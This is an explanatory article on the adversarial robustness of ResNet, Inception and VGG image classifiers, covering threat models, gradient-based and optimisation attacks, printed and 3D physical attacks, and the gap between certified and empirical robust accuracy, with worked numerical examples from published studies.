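# Adversarial robustness of ResNet, Inception and VGG image classifiers: what attacks show and what can be proved

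## What a robustness guarantee is and how robust accuracy is measured

An image classifier takes the pixel values of a picture and returns one label from a fixed list. Convolutional neural networks, the standard design for the task since 2012, slide small filters over the picture, layer after layer, and learn the numbers in those filters from labelled examples. An attacker can often make such a network return a wrong label by changing every pixel by an amount too small to see. Researchers call the altered input an adversarial example. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) made GoogLeNet, one of the strongest networks of that year, return a different label for a photograph by shifting its pixel values by 0.007, about the smallest step that an 8-bit image can record.

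Descriptions of these networks often mention "limited robustness guarantees". This can mean that a network resists small changes to an image but nobody has proved it, or that it fails to resist them, so no proof is possible. To tell which is the case, we need to count both the images on which attacks fail and the images for which robustness has been proved.

### The networks and the two datasets

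Most of the evidence comes from two image datasets, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images, all in colour and 32×32 pixels, divided into ten classes. ImageNet, in its usual competition form, has 1,000 classes, 1.28 million training images and 50,000 validation images. Researchers commonly test on the validation images because the organisers withhold the labels of the official test set. A typical ImageNet network takes a crop of 224×224 pixels as input, which is 150,528 numbers, compared with 3,072 for a CIFAR-10 image.

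VGG is the simplest of the three architectures. In *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition*, Simonyan and Zisserman (2014) stacked layers of 3×3 filters because three such layers cover a 7×7 patch with fewer weights than one layer of 7×7 filters. VGG-16 has 138 million parameters in 16 weight layers.

*Going Deeper with Convolutions* (2014) introduced the Inception architecture and its first example, GoogLeNet. An Inception module runs convolutions of several sizes side by side and merges their outputs, so one layer can detect patterns of different sizes (*A Non-Technical Survey on Deep Convolutional Neural Network Architectures*, 2018). Szegedy, Vanhoucke and colleagues then split the larger filters into chains of small ones in *Rethinking the Inception Architecture for Computer Vision* (2015). The result, Inception v3, takes 299×299-pixel images, has fewer than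 25 million parameters and misclassifies 21.2% of ImageNet validation images.

He, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, found that a plain 34-layer network made more errors on ImageNet than an 18-layer one (28.54% against 27.94%), even on its training data. They introduced ResNet, which uses a shortcut to add each block's input x to its output, y = F(x) + x, so the layers inside the block learn only a correction F. With shortcuts, the 34-layer network's error fell to 25.03%. The ResNet family ranges from 18 to 152 layers and includes the 50-layer ResNet-50. Zagoruyko and Komodakis (2016), in *Wide Residual Networks*, used fewer layers with more filters in each. Their WRN-28-10 has 28 convolutional layers, ten times the original width and 36.5 million parameters, and it misclassifies 4.17% of the CIFAR-10 test images.

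ResNet, Inception and VGG are architectures, meaning layouts of layers, but robustness depends on the weights learned in training. Two ResNet-50s can behave very differently under attack if one was trained on ordinary photographs and the other on adversarial examples. Even the random seed used in training matters. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) reports that, between models that differed only in their seed, the standard deviation of provable robustness exceeded the improvements that much of the literature claims. The tasks were small (handwritten digits, and frost in images of Mars), so the spread may be different for an ImageNet network. A robustness result therefore applies to a particular trained ResNet-50 rather than to the architecture.

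### What the attacker may do

A claim of robustness also needs a threat model. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) recommends that it specify the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. The goal is usually to make the classifier give any wrong label, but a targeted attacker wants a particular one.

The attacker's capability is normally a limit, ε, on the size of the change, which is commonly measured in one of two ways. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel value. The ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length of the whole change, or the square root of the sum of the squared changes. On a scale from 0 to 1, an ℓ∞ limit of ε = 8/255 lets every 8-bit value move up or down by at most eight steps. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public ranking of defended models, adopted limits that have become reference points: 8/255 in ℓ∞ and 0.5 in ℓ2 for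 CIFAR-10, and 4/255 in ℓ∞ for ImageNet. Changes this small should not alter any picture's true label, so a new answer counts as the model's error.

The ℓ∞ and ℓ2 limits allow different sets of changes, and neither set contains the other. Moving all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255, as the ℓ∞ limit allows, gives a change of ℓ2 length 1.74, more than three times the ℓ2 limit of 0.5. The ℓ2 limit allows an attacker to change a single value by 0.5, half its range, which the ℓ∞ limit forbids. Robust accuracy measured under one norm therefore cannot replace a measurement under the other. Both sets are also narrow, and Croce and colleagues call robustness to such changes necessary but not sufficient, since a real attacker might rotate the picture or alter its colours.

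A white-box attacker has the model's architecture and weights and can compute anything its owner can. A black-box attacker can only submit images and see the outputs, or build adversarial examples on a substitute network and hope they also fool the target. Authors use these terms in different senses, which *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) criticizes. It argues that a compelling threat model must at least grant the attacker the architecture, the training algorithm and the ability to query the model. A robustness proof holds whatever the attacker knows, because it shows that no permitted change to the image alters the label.

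### The condition at one image

A classifier f with weights θ computes a score for every class and returns the label with the highest score. Take an image x₀ with true label y₀. Li, Xie and Li (2020), in *SoK*, a survey of certified robustness, express the condition for robustness as a minimisation, which amounts to

$$\min_{\|x-x_0\|_p\le\varepsilon}\big[f_\theta(x)_{y_0}-f_\theta(x)_{y'}\big]>0\quad\text{for every label } y'\neq y_0 .$$

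The bracket is the margin by which the correct label beats a rival y′. The minimum runs over every image x within distance ε of the original, where p is 2 or ∞. If the smallest margin is positive, the model returns the correct label everywhere in that region. A robustness guarantee, or certificate, is a proof of this inequality for one image, one trained model and one threat model. A model's true robust accuracy is the share of test images for which the inequality holds, whether or not anyone can prove it.

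Checking every permitted image is infeasible. At 8/255, each value of a CIFAR-10 image can take up to 17 levels, so the number of permitted images has about 3,780 digits. More efficient exact methods exist, but the problem is NP-complete, as Li and colleagues note, and these methods do not scale to networks of ordinary size. In practice, researchers bound the smallest margin from above and below. They use attacks to search for a permitted image with a negative margin, and proofs to find a lower bound on the margin.

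### Two attacks that follow the gradient

Goodfellow and colleagues devised the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which takes a single step:

$$x_{\text{adv}} = x+\varepsilon\,\operatorname{sgn}\!\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y)\big).$$

L is the loss, which training minimises by changing the model's weights; it is large when the model gives the correct label y a low probability. The attacker instead keeps the weights fixed and changes the picture to raise the loss. The gradient ∇ₓL shows how fast the loss rises as each pixel value rises. The function sgn keeps only the sign of each entry, +1 or −1, and ε sets the size of the change, so every pixel value moves by the full permitted amount in the direction that raises the loss. Because pixel values must stay between 0 and 255, the attacker then clips the result to that range, as *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) explains.

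The attack uses the sign of the gradient because of an argument about linear functions. Suppose a unit in the network computes a weighted sum of n inputs, with weights of average magnitude m. Shifting every input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign changes the sum by εmn, while the ℓ∞ size of the perturbation remains ε, however large n is. An ImageNet network has about 150,000 inputs, so many invisible changes can add up to one large effect. Random noise of the same size has much less effect because its contributions mostly cancel. On CIFAR-10, with ε = 0.1 on rescaled pixel values, this single step gave a convolutional network an error rate of 87.15%.

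The loss of a deep network is not linear, though, and a direction that is right at the start of the step may be wrong by the end. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) points out that FGSM's designers meant it to be fast rather than optimal. Projected gradient descent (PGD) replaces the single stride with many short ones. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the centre of their work on both attack and defence:

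$$x^{t+1}=\Pi_{x+S}\Big(x^{t}+\alpha\,\operatorname{sgn}\!\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x^{t},y)\big)\Big).$$

Here xᵗ is the image after t steps, and the attacker computes the gradient afresh at each one. The step size α is normally smaller than ε. S is the set of permitted changes, and Π, the projection, returns any image that has left the permitted region to the nearest point inside it. Under an ℓ∞ limit this amounts to capping each value separately. Say a pixel starts at 100, the limit is eight levels and the step is two. Four upward steps bring it to 108; a fifth would make 110, and the projection sets it back to 108. (Under an ℓ2 limit the attacker usually steps along the scaled gradient itself, and the projection shrinks the whole change to length ε.)

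PGD commonly starts at a random point inside the region. A careful evaluator runs it from several such points and counts the image as broken if any run succeeds. The starting point made little difference when Mądry and colleagues ran the attack from 100,000 random starts on each of five images from CIFAR-10 and the digit set MNIST. For each image, the final losses were close together, with no outliers. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. The experiment is decent evidence about how the search behaves on a few images, but, as they acknowledged, it cannot rule out an isolated bad point that gradients do not lead to.

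### Two bounds on one number

A successful attack settles the matter for its image: anyone can feed the altered picture to the model and watch it fail. A failed attack settles nothing. With proofs it is the other way round. A certificate establishes robustness, while a failed attempt at one means, as Li and colleagues put it, either that the model is not robust at that image or that the method is too loose to show that it is. Every image with a valid certificate is truly robust, and every truly robust image survives every attack. Counting images therefore gives

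$$\text{certified accuracy}\;\le\;\text{true robust accuracy}\;\le\;\text{empirical robust accuracy}.$$

Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the model classifies correctly and for which there is a proof that no perturbation allowed by the threat model changes the prediction. Empirical robust accuracy is the share that the model still classifies correctly after the attacks. Some proofs are statistical and carry a small, stated chance of error, so certified accuracy is then a lower bound on true robust accuracy only up to that chance. The guarantee gap is the difference between empirical robust accuracy and certified accuracy for the same model and threat model.

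A weak attack gives a loose upper bound on robust accuracy. A badly chosen step size or too few iterations can make a model look more robust than it is, so evaluators have moved to AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks, and to attacks designed for the particular defence. *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (2025) reports both bounds for one model, whose accuracy under AutoAttack was higher than its certified accuracy at every perturbation size tested. If the certified accuracy had been higher at any size, there would have been a mistake in the proof or the code. The comparison is therefore a check on soundness, but it does not show how close either bound is to the true robust accuracy.

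In a hypothetical example, a model classifies 760 of 1,000 test images correctly. An attack finds adversarial examples for 410 of the 760, and the model still classifies the other 350 correctly. A verification method proves robustness for 120 of those 350.

| Images | What anyone knows about them |
|---|---|
| 240 | The model errs on the unaltered image |
| 410 | An adversarial example exists |
| 230 | The attack failed, and there is no proof |
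| 120 | A proof exists |

Clean accuracy is 76%, empirical robust accuracy is 35% and certified accuracy is 12%. The true robust accuracy is therefore between 12% and 35%, and the guarantee gap is 23 percentage points, or 230 undecided images. If a stronger attack breaks 60 of these images and a tighter proof certifies 50 others, the range becomes 17% to 29%, and the gap shrinks to 12 points without any change to the model. No proof can recover the 410 correctly classified images that already have a known counterexample, so only a different model can do better on those.

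Croce and colleagues say that attacks typically give much tighter bounds than proofs do, especially when the model was not trained with the proof in mind. If so, most of the 230 undecided images would be robust. But this is a tendency among models that have been subjected to strong attacks, and a defence that merely disrupts the attack produces undecided images that are not robust at all.

"Limited guarantees" can now mean at least three things. If attacks break all but five of the 760 images, empirical robust accuracy is 0.5%, and the guarantee gap is at most half a point even with no proofs. Guarantees are limited in this case because the model has almost no robustness to prove. If 500 images survive every attack tried so far and no proof covers any of them, the gap is 50 points and the true robust accuracy may lie anywhere between zero and 50%. The guarantee is missing, and the robustness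 may be missing too. The model in the table is a mixed case, with a guarantee for 120 images and an open question about 230. A small gap alone therefore doesn't show that a model is robust, because the gap is small both when attacks succeed on nearly every image and when proofs cover almost every image that survives them.

### Gaps within a model and distances between models

Surveys of progress often compare the best accuracy under attack with the best certified accuracy, but the two figures usually belong to different models. Suppose model A, trained against attacks, correctly classifies 700 of 1,000 images under attack but has no certificates, while model B, built to be provable, correctly classifies 450 under attack and has certificates for 400. Subtracting B's certified accuracy from A's empirical robust accuracy gives a gap of 30 percentage points. That gap doesn't match the number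 of undecided images (those classified correctly under attack but not certified) in either model, since A has 700 and B has 50. A perfect proof method applied to B would close at most five of the 30 points. The rest comes from differences in training, size and data.

*VanillaBench* (2026) measured how much less accurate robust models are than ordinary ones on unaltered images. On ImageNet, the average shortfall was 17.88 points against the best ordinary model and far smaller against the median one. On all four of the benchmark's tracks, the shortfall was also smaller against ordinary models with the same architecture than against the best one, so part of the accuracy loss that seemed to come from robustness came from using a weaker network.

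The difference between certified accuracy and accuracy under attack is a guarantee gap only if both figures use the same model weights, test images, norm and ε. *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (2026) plots certified accuracy under ℓ2 limits beside accuracy under ℓ∞ attacks for the same design, and acknowledges the mismatch. The two norms permit different changes to an image, so the distance between those curves is not a guarantee gap. Mismatches are easiest to miss with randomized smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes a vote. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) describes a notable gap between empirical and certified robustness for this method. The certificate covers the vote, so the attack has to target the vote too, because attacking the underlying network alone tests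 a different classifier.

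## An ordinary ResNet-50 under attack

An undefended ResNet-50, trained only to label ordinary photographs correctly, ranks last of the 30 models in the RobustBench table for ImageNet. It classifies 76.52% of clean images correctly, but Croce and colleagues report 0.00% accuracy under AutoAttack with an ℓ∞ limit of 4/255.

The benchmark's example command for ImageNet uses 5,000 validation images, so even one image classified correctly under attack would raise the accuracy from zero to 0.02%. On a set of that size, the network classifies about 3,826 images correctly before the attack and about none after it. If the 5,000 images are a fair sample, the network would correctly classify less than about 0.06% of all such photographs under attack, with 95% confidence.

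AutoAttack runs four attacks in sequence, each on the images where the earlier ones failed. Croce and colleagues describe the first two as versions of PGD that adjust their own step size. One raises the ordinary training loss, and the other uses a loss that is based on the margin between class scores and does not change when all the scores are multiplied by a constant. The third attack looks for the smallest change to the image that produces a chosen wrong label, and the fourth, Square Attack, works without gradients.

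The benchmark's undefended CIFAR-10 model is a WRN-28-10, the wide variant of ResNet, rather than a ResNet-50, but the outcome is the same. It classifies 94.78% of clean test images correctly and 0.00% under AutoAttack, whether the perturbation limit is 8/255 in ℓ∞ or 0.5 in ℓ2.

Both networks keep much more of their accuracy under accidental damage than under attack, even though the damage is often plainly visible. The direction of a change therefore matters more than its visibility. ImageNet-C adds noise, blur, fog or compression to the ImageNet validation images, and the undefended ResNet-50 still classifies 39.48% of them correctly. The WRN-28-10 gets 73.46% on the CIFAR-10 equivalent.

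*Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) argues that AutoAttack at 8/255 alters images so much that a simple detector would catch nearly all of them, and that the attack becomes less effective as image resolution rises. The point about detection is fair for a system that runs a detector before the classifier. The ResNet-50 in the table has no detector, and it misclassifies every image at 4/255, even at full ImageNet resolution.

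### Smaller perturbations

Measuring robustness at a single perturbation limit ε can be misleading. *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2023) cites two earlier comparisons of convolutional networks with transformers, a newer design built on attention rather than convolution. One found transformers more robust and the other found no difference, a conflict Liu and colleagues attribute to the use of different values of ε. They instead use binary search to find the smallest ε at which an attack succeeds on each image, then plot a robustness curve showing the share of images still classified correctly at each ε.

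The true accuracy curve cannot rise as ε grows, because a larger limit permits every change that a smaller one does. An accuracy of zero at 4/255 therefore implies zero at 8/255, but it does not determine the accuracy at 1/255.

The smallest possible change to a pixel value in an 8-bit image is one level, or 1/255 of the full range. To make a smaller change, an attacker has to feed the network numbers that no 8-bit image contains.

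*BreakingBED* (2021) attacked a ResNet-50 with 75.43% clean accuracy on ImageNet, using PGD with very few steps and two small perturbation limits. The table gives the accuracy that remained.

| PGD steps | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25.77% | 3.35% |
| 3 | 16.07% | 0.94% |
| 4 | 9.83% | 0.43% |
| 5 | 5.91% | 0.27% |

These limits are on the paper's own scale, so they should not be read as fractions of 255. At the smaller limit, each extra step broke roughly two fifths of the images still classified correctly. Accuracy was still falling when the attack stopped, so the 5.91% is a loose upper bound. At the larger limit, two steps broke all but a few images.

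Adding steps to an attack eventually has little further effect. In *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations* (2019), 20 steps of PGD, with a limit of 3.0 on a different scale from the earlier limits, cut a standard ResNet-50's accuracy from 76.13% to 0.13%. Increasing to 100 steps made only a marginal difference. On Restricted ImageNet, which has fewer classes, a standard ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 98.01% to 4.74%, so high clean accuracy on an easier task gave little protection.

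Under a weak attack, measured accuracy can rise as the perturbation limit ε grows. In *Defense-friendly Images in Adversarial Attacks* (2020), a ResNet with 75.9% clean accuracy scored 7.4% under single-step FGSM at ε = 0.01, 7.6% at 0.02 and 9.6% at 0.04. True robust accuracy cannot rise with ε, so the increase must come from the attack, most likely because the larger step overshoots. PGD, which adjusts its direction at every step, reduced accuracy to 0.0% at all three limits.

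The same paper put together sets of unusually resistant images. On one of them, the ResNet kept 99.8% accuracy under PGD with a limit of 0.01, 45.0% at 0.02 and 17.7% at 0.04. Such images are rare. On three randomly chosen sets of 5,000 images, accuracy at 0.01 was 0.0%, 0.0% and 0.1%.

Goodfellow and colleagues made the best-known adversarial example by changing a photograph of a panda by about one level, after which GoogLeNet labelled it a gibbon. The example proves that one level can be enough for one picture and one network, but it gives no failure rate. The accuracy of ResNets falls steeply when small changes are allowed, but the measurements don't establish how much accuracy is left at exactly 1/255.

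### The linear argument in numbers

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks are vulnerable because they are too close to linear. A linear function of very many inputs can change a lot when each input changes only slightly. Before 2014, the usual suspicion was instead that deep networks were too irregular, with extreme non-linearity producing odd pockets of error.

An ImageNet picture of 224×224 pixels in three colours has 150,528 values. Suppose that a class score is a weighted sum of them and that every weight has size 0.01, some positive and some negative. An attacker with a limit of 4/255, or about 0.0157, raises each value that has a positive weight and lowers each value that has a negative one. Every value then contributes 0.0157 × 0.01 to the sum, and all the contributions have the same sign:

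$$\varepsilon m n=\frac{4}{255}\times 0.01\times 150{,}528\approx 23.6 .$$

If the signs are random instead, the typical shift grows only with the square root of the number of inputs:

$$\varepsilon m\sqrt{n}=\frac{4}{255}\times 0.01\times 388\approx 0.06 .$$

A classifier normally turns scores into probabilities by exponentiating them, so a lead of 5 over a rival class already gives odds of about 148 to 1. A shift of 23.6 is more than four times the size of that lead and would overturn it, whereas a shift of 0.06 would barely change it.

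The two results differ by a factor of √n, about 388, whatever the size of the weights. The 23.6 is less certain because it depends on the assumed weight size of 0.01, and networks with more inputs tend to have smaller weights. If the weights shrink in proportion to 1/√n, they are about 0.0026 here, and the aligned shift is about 6.1, which is still enough to reverse a lead of 5.

No unit in a real ResNet-50 adds up all 150,528 values. A first-layer filter covers 7×7 pixels in three colours, or 147 values, and with weights of 0.01 the aligned change moves its output by only 0.023, so the argument has to apply to the network as a whole. Near a given picture, a linear function of the pixels approximates the lead of the correct class, and its weights are the entries of the gradient. The predicted loss of lead is ε times the sum of the absolute gradient entries, which is the quantity FGSM exploits.

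FGSM is exact for logistic regression, a purely linear classifier. Goodfellow and colleagues trained one to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, and the attack raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99% at ε = 0.25. Deep networks, however, commonly use units that output zero for a negative input and pass a positive one through unchanged. Such a network is linear only within regions of the input space, and its slope changes at every boundary between them.

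*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the basic assumption of the linear explanation by computing where the boundaries between linear regions lie along a line from a picture to its FGSM version. The two images were in different linear regions, and the network was significantly more non-linear in the adversarial direction than in a random one. The paper concludes that this falsifies the assumption.

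The linear argument fails if taken literally, but a weaker version survives, in which the slope may change from region to region as long as the loss mostly keeps rising along the chosen direction. The FGSM figures above fit this version well. At ε = 0.01, one straight step broke about 90% of the images that the ResNet had classified correctly, which would be hard to explain if the initial gradient were useless beyond the first boundary. PGD broke the rest by recalculating the gradient at each step. High dimension and rough linearity explain why the attack is so easy, but they do not give the exact distance at which a particular image fails.

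### More data and newer training recipes

The undefended ResNet-50 learned from 1.28 million images, which is little by current standards. Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, asked whether more would help. They compared 36 vision models with training sets of 1.2 million to 22 billion images, using six kinds of attack:

- random shifts in hue, saturation, contrast or brightness
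- translucent geometric masks laid over the picture, in two separate families
- objects cut out and placed on black or noisy backgrounds
- the noise, blur, weather and digital corruptions of ImageNet-C
- paintings, sketches and other renditions from ImageNet-R

The attack success rate is the share of initially correctly classified images that the model gets wrong after the change. ResNet-50 was among the weakest models, with an average rate of nearly 50%. The best, a large self-supervised model called DINOv2-G, had a rate of 10.3%.

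Fitted against data alone, the success rate fell by 3.16 percentage points for every tenfold increase in training images. But the models with more data also tended to be larger (the correlation was 0.59), so Zimmerli and colleagues fitted both together:

$$\text{ASR}=-0.46\log_{10}(\text{images})-12.53\log_{10}(\text{parameters})+137.67 .$$

Going from 1.2 million to 22 billion images lowers the predicted success rate by about 13.5 points in the first fit and about 2 in the second. The 36 models also differ in design and training method, so there are too few to separate the two influences cleanly, and I would not rely on the exact coefficients. But neither fit suggests that data alone would fix the problem. The study extrapolates the trend for training sets not gathered from the web and estimates that a success rate of zero would take about 263 trillion images.

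These attacks also differ greatly from AutoAttack. Zimmerli and colleagues placed no limit on the size of the change, and many of their pictures look obviously altered. Their attacker has no access to the model's weights or gradients. Most importantly, the distortions do not depend on the model. A mask of a given shape and opacity covers the picture in the same way whichever network classifies it, whereas PGD searches for a change that makes a particular network misclassify the picture. A lower success rate in this study therefore means better resistance to broad, visible distortions but gives no bound on robust accuracy at 4/255. Zimmerli and colleagues leave gradient-based attacks to future work.

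*Beyond Accuracy* (Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues, 2025) tested 326 ImageNet models with FGSM and PGD, which both use gradients. It scored each model by taking the geometric mean of its accuracies under the two attacks and dividing by its clean accuracy. A score of 1 means that the attacks did no damage, and 0 means that at least one of them made the model misclassify every image. The ordinary ResNet-50 scored 0.03, which is what a network would get if it kept 10% of its correct answers under FGSM and 1% under PGD.

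More training data made almost no difference for convolutional networks. Fourteen of them averaged 0.14 when trained on standard ImageNet and 0.15 when trained on ImageNet-21k, which has about 14 million images. Sixteen transformers scored lower with the larger dataset, at 0.17 compared with 0.21.

The training recipe seemed to matter much more. Hesse and colleagues looked at a recipe called A1, which combines heavier data augmentation, a multi-label training objective and a modern optimiser over 600 passes through the data. Across 19 models, it raised the average score from 0.12 to 0.47, with no adversarial examples in training. FGSM can leave at most 100% of correct answers intact, so a score of 0.47 means that PGD left at least 22% intact. Shorter versions of the recipe scored 0.41 (300 passes) and 0.32 (100 passes).

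Hesse and colleagues suggest that the longer training moves the decision boundaries further from the images. It may instead make the gradients less useful to an attacker without removing the adversarial examples, which is known as gradient masking. Scores under FGSM and PGD alone cannot separate the two explanations. Hesse and colleagues also compared their measure with AutoAttack and report very similar conclusions, which counts in favour of a real gain. But that agreement concerns the measure in general, so it doesn't show how much accuracy the A1 models would keep under AutoAttack. On ordinary corruptions, the A1 models' accuracy relative to clean images dropped from 0.50 to 0.06.

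Goodfellow and colleagues reported that older remedies, such as dropout (randomly switching off units during training), pretraining and averaging several models, did not significantly reduce vulnerability. Adding random noise to the training images also helped little. On handwritten digits, a network trained without noise misclassified 89.4% of FGSM examples, while two noise-trained versions misclassified 86.2% and 90.4%. This agrees with the arithmetic above, because random noise almost never points in the one direction in which the weights add up, so noisy training images rarely contain the changes an attacker would choose.

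### What a proof could still cover

The undefended ResNet-50 classifies roughly 3,826 of the photographs correctly. AutoAttack found a change within the 4/255 limit that alters the predicted label of each one, so any certificate of robustness at 4/255 would be false. Certified accuracy on these images is therefore exactly zero, and so is the guarantee gap.

The same pictures are counterexamples at every larger ℓ∞ limit. Some images that fail at 4/255 could be robust at 1/255 or 2/255, so it may be possible to prove robustness at those smaller limits. Even at 4/255, a photograph outside the 5,000 might have a valid certificate, but by the sampling bound above, fewer than about one in 1,600 would.

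The impossibility applies only to this set of weights. Goodfellow and colleagues point out that a network with a large enough hidden layer can approximate any function arbitrarily closely, including functions that stay constant around each training image. Ordinary training doesn't require the network to learn such a function. Zimmerli and colleagues saw how much the weights matter when they tested two ResNet-50s on images from ten easy classes under a heavy geometric mask. The standard model classified 26.17% of the images correctly. The other, which had been trained for three further passes with a different mask on half the images, classified 87.16% correctly.

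## Inception: attacks by optimisation, printed photographs and solid objects

PGD searches for the most damaging change within a limit ε. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, instead chose a wrong label and searched for the smallest change that would produce it. Their targets included Inception v3, which other researchers used to test whether adversarial examples still work when photographed.

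### The smallest change that works

The attacker wants the network to give image x the wrong label t, and wants the change δ to be as short as possible. The label condition is awkward for gradient methods because a label switches abruptly, so Carlini and Wagner replaced it with a penalty:

$$\min_{\delta}\ \|\delta\|_2^2+c\cdot f(x+\delta),\qquad f(x')=\max\Big(\max_{i\neq t}Z(x')_i-Z(x')_t,\ 0\Big).$$

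Z(x')ᵢ is the network's score for class i before it converts scores to probabilities. The penalty f is the amount by which the target label's score falls below the highest score, and it reaches zero when the two are equal. The constant c sets the weight of this penalty relative to the size of the change to the picture.

Suppose the target label's score is 4 below the leading score, and the gap shrinks by 20 for every unit of distance s in the best direction. The attacker minimises s² + c(4 − 20s), which is lowest at s = 10c as long as the target still trails. With c = 0.01 the search stops at s = 0.1, where the target is still 2 behind, so the attack fails. With c = 0.02 it stops at s = 0.2, where the scores are equal. A larger c also gives s = 0.2 in this example, but on a real network the distance then has almost no effect on the first steps, and the search often ends further from the original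 image than necessary. Carlini and Wagner therefore use binary search to find the smallest c that works for each image.

They compared seven penalties, and the choice mattered. The ordinary training loss had an average gradient of about 2⁻²⁰ near the original picture and 2⁻¹ at the nearest adversarial example, so a c large enough to start the search is far too large by the end. The gap between scores changes at a steadier rate, which means one c can work throughout the search.

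To keep the picture valid, the attacker writes each pixel value as ½(tanh w + 1), which stays between 0 and 1, and searches over w. The attacker then rounds the values to whole 8-bit levels and, if rounding makes the attack fail, adjusts individual values until it works again.

Carlini and Wagner attacked Inception v3 using 1,000 ImageNet pictures that the network had classified correctly. They ran a separate attack for each measure of the change's size, and every attack succeeded on every picture. The table gives the average change.

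| Wrong label sought | ℓ2 length | Largest change to a value (ℓ∞) | Pixels changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 0.32 | 0.004 | 48 |
| Chosen at random | 0.96 | 0.006 | 410 |
| The least likely | 2.22 | 0.01 | 5,200 |

These attacks had no upper limit on the change, so a 100% success rate means little without the size of the changes. An Inception v3 input has 89,401 pixels, so 48 of them are about 0.05% of the picture. With ε adjusted for each picture and averaging 0.004, FGSM also produced some wrong label every time, but it produced a randomly chosen label for only 2% of pictures.

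One 8-bit level is about 0.0039, so an average of 0.004 implies that a single level was enough for most pictures. Even if the table rounded the average down from 0.0045, no more than about 15% of the pictures can have needed two levels. If the averages describe the rounded images, Inception v3 keeps at most about 15% of its correct answers at ε = 1/255. Carlini and Wagner also claim that flipping the lowest bit of each pixel can produce any desired label. Their averages of 0.006 and 0.01, about 1.5 and 2.5 levels, do not support this as a general rule.

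### Photographs of printed attacks

These attacks assume that the attacker can give the network exact pixel values. In *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) tested what happens when the network receives the altered image through a camera. They printed clean and adversarial pictures side by side on an office printer and photographed the pages with a handheld phone in normal indoor light. Software then used QR codes in the corners of each page to correct the perspective and crop the pictures for Inception v3 to classify.

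They tried FGSM and two iterative methods that change each pixel value by one level per step. The basic iterative method raises the loss on the correct label, and the other pushes the prediction towards the label to which the network gives the lowest probability. For each method and limit, they drew 102 pictures at random. The table gives the share of successful digital attacks that still fooled the network after the pictures were printed and photographed.

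| ε, in 8-bit levels | FGSM | Basic iterative | Least likely label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 87.5% | 59.6% | 27.8% |
| 8 | 66.7% | 47.9% | 13.7% |
| 4 | 53.3% | 47.6% | 9.7% |
| 2 | 38.9% | 28.3% | 17.9% |

The attacks rank in the opposite order on photographs and on digital files. At 16 levels, the least-likely-label attack left the network with 1.0% accuracy on the digital files and 60.0% on the photographs, while FGSM left it with about 36% on both. Kurakin and colleagues suggest that iterative methods rely on finer patterns, which printing and photography destroy more easily. Tests with simulated damage support this. Changes in brightness and contrast undid few attacks, but blur, noise and JPEG compression could undo 80% to 90% of the iterative ones.

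Photography causes errors on clean pictures too, so some of the survivors in the table were misclassified because of the photography and not the attack. With the least likely label at four levels, the network's accuracy was almost the same on clean photographs (76.8%) as on adversarial ones (75.8%). Some of the rates are also based on fewer than 50 successful digital attacks. The FGSM result at 16 levels is much more reliable, because accuracy on clean photographs was 79.8%, more than twice the accuracy on adversarial ones.

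Kurakin and colleagues also tested pictures that the digital attack had caused to be mislabelled with at least 80% confidence. FGSM attacks survived being photographed more often on these pictures, at 94.9% for 16 levels, but the survival rate for the basic iterative method dropped to 40.0%. High confidence on the digital file therefore did not reliably predict whether an attack would still work in a photograph.

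None of these attacks took the printer or camera into account. *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (2024) repeated the experiment with six pictures at limits of 2 to 16 levels. The ordinary FGSM and PGD attacks no longer worked after printing. The paper then computed the loss from the network's predictions on the photographed prints, and the revised attacks reduced accuracy to zero in many cases. Six pictures are too few to estimate a failure rate, but they show that a printed attack may fail because it was badly prepared rather than because the network is robust.

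### Objects that fool the network from many angles

A flat page photographed straight on is an easy case. If the camera moves, the picture rotates, shrinks and changes in brightness, and an attack prepared for one view often fails in the next. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, built the variation into the search with a method called expectation over transformation:

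$$\max_{x'}\ \mathbb{E}_{g\sim T}\Big[\log P\big(y_{\text{adv}}\mid g(x')\big)-\lambda\,\big\|\mathrm{LAB}(g(x'))-\mathrm{LAB}(g(x))\big\|_2\Big].$$

T is a distribution of transformations, such as rotations, changes of distance and camera noise, and g is one draw from it. The first term rewards a high probability for the wrong label y_adv in the transformed picture. The second penalises visible difference, measured in LAB, a colour space in which distance roughly matches perceived difference. The constant λ sets their relative weight.

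The attacker cannot compute the average over all transformations, so each step uses a random sample of them. For a solid object, x' is the surface texture and g produces a picture of the object from one viewpoint. With the viewpoint and lighting fixed, every pixel in that picture is a weighted sum of texture pixels plus a constant, so the attacker can compute the gradient with respect to the texture. Athalye and colleagues averaged the loss over batches of 40 views and used the gradient of that average to update the texture.

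Inception v3 returned the attacker's randomly chosen label for an average of 96.4% of the rotated and rescaled versions of 1,000 flat ImageNet pictures, with rotations of up to 22.5 degrees either way. For 200 simulated solid objects, made from ten shapes with 20 target labels each, the average was 83.4%.

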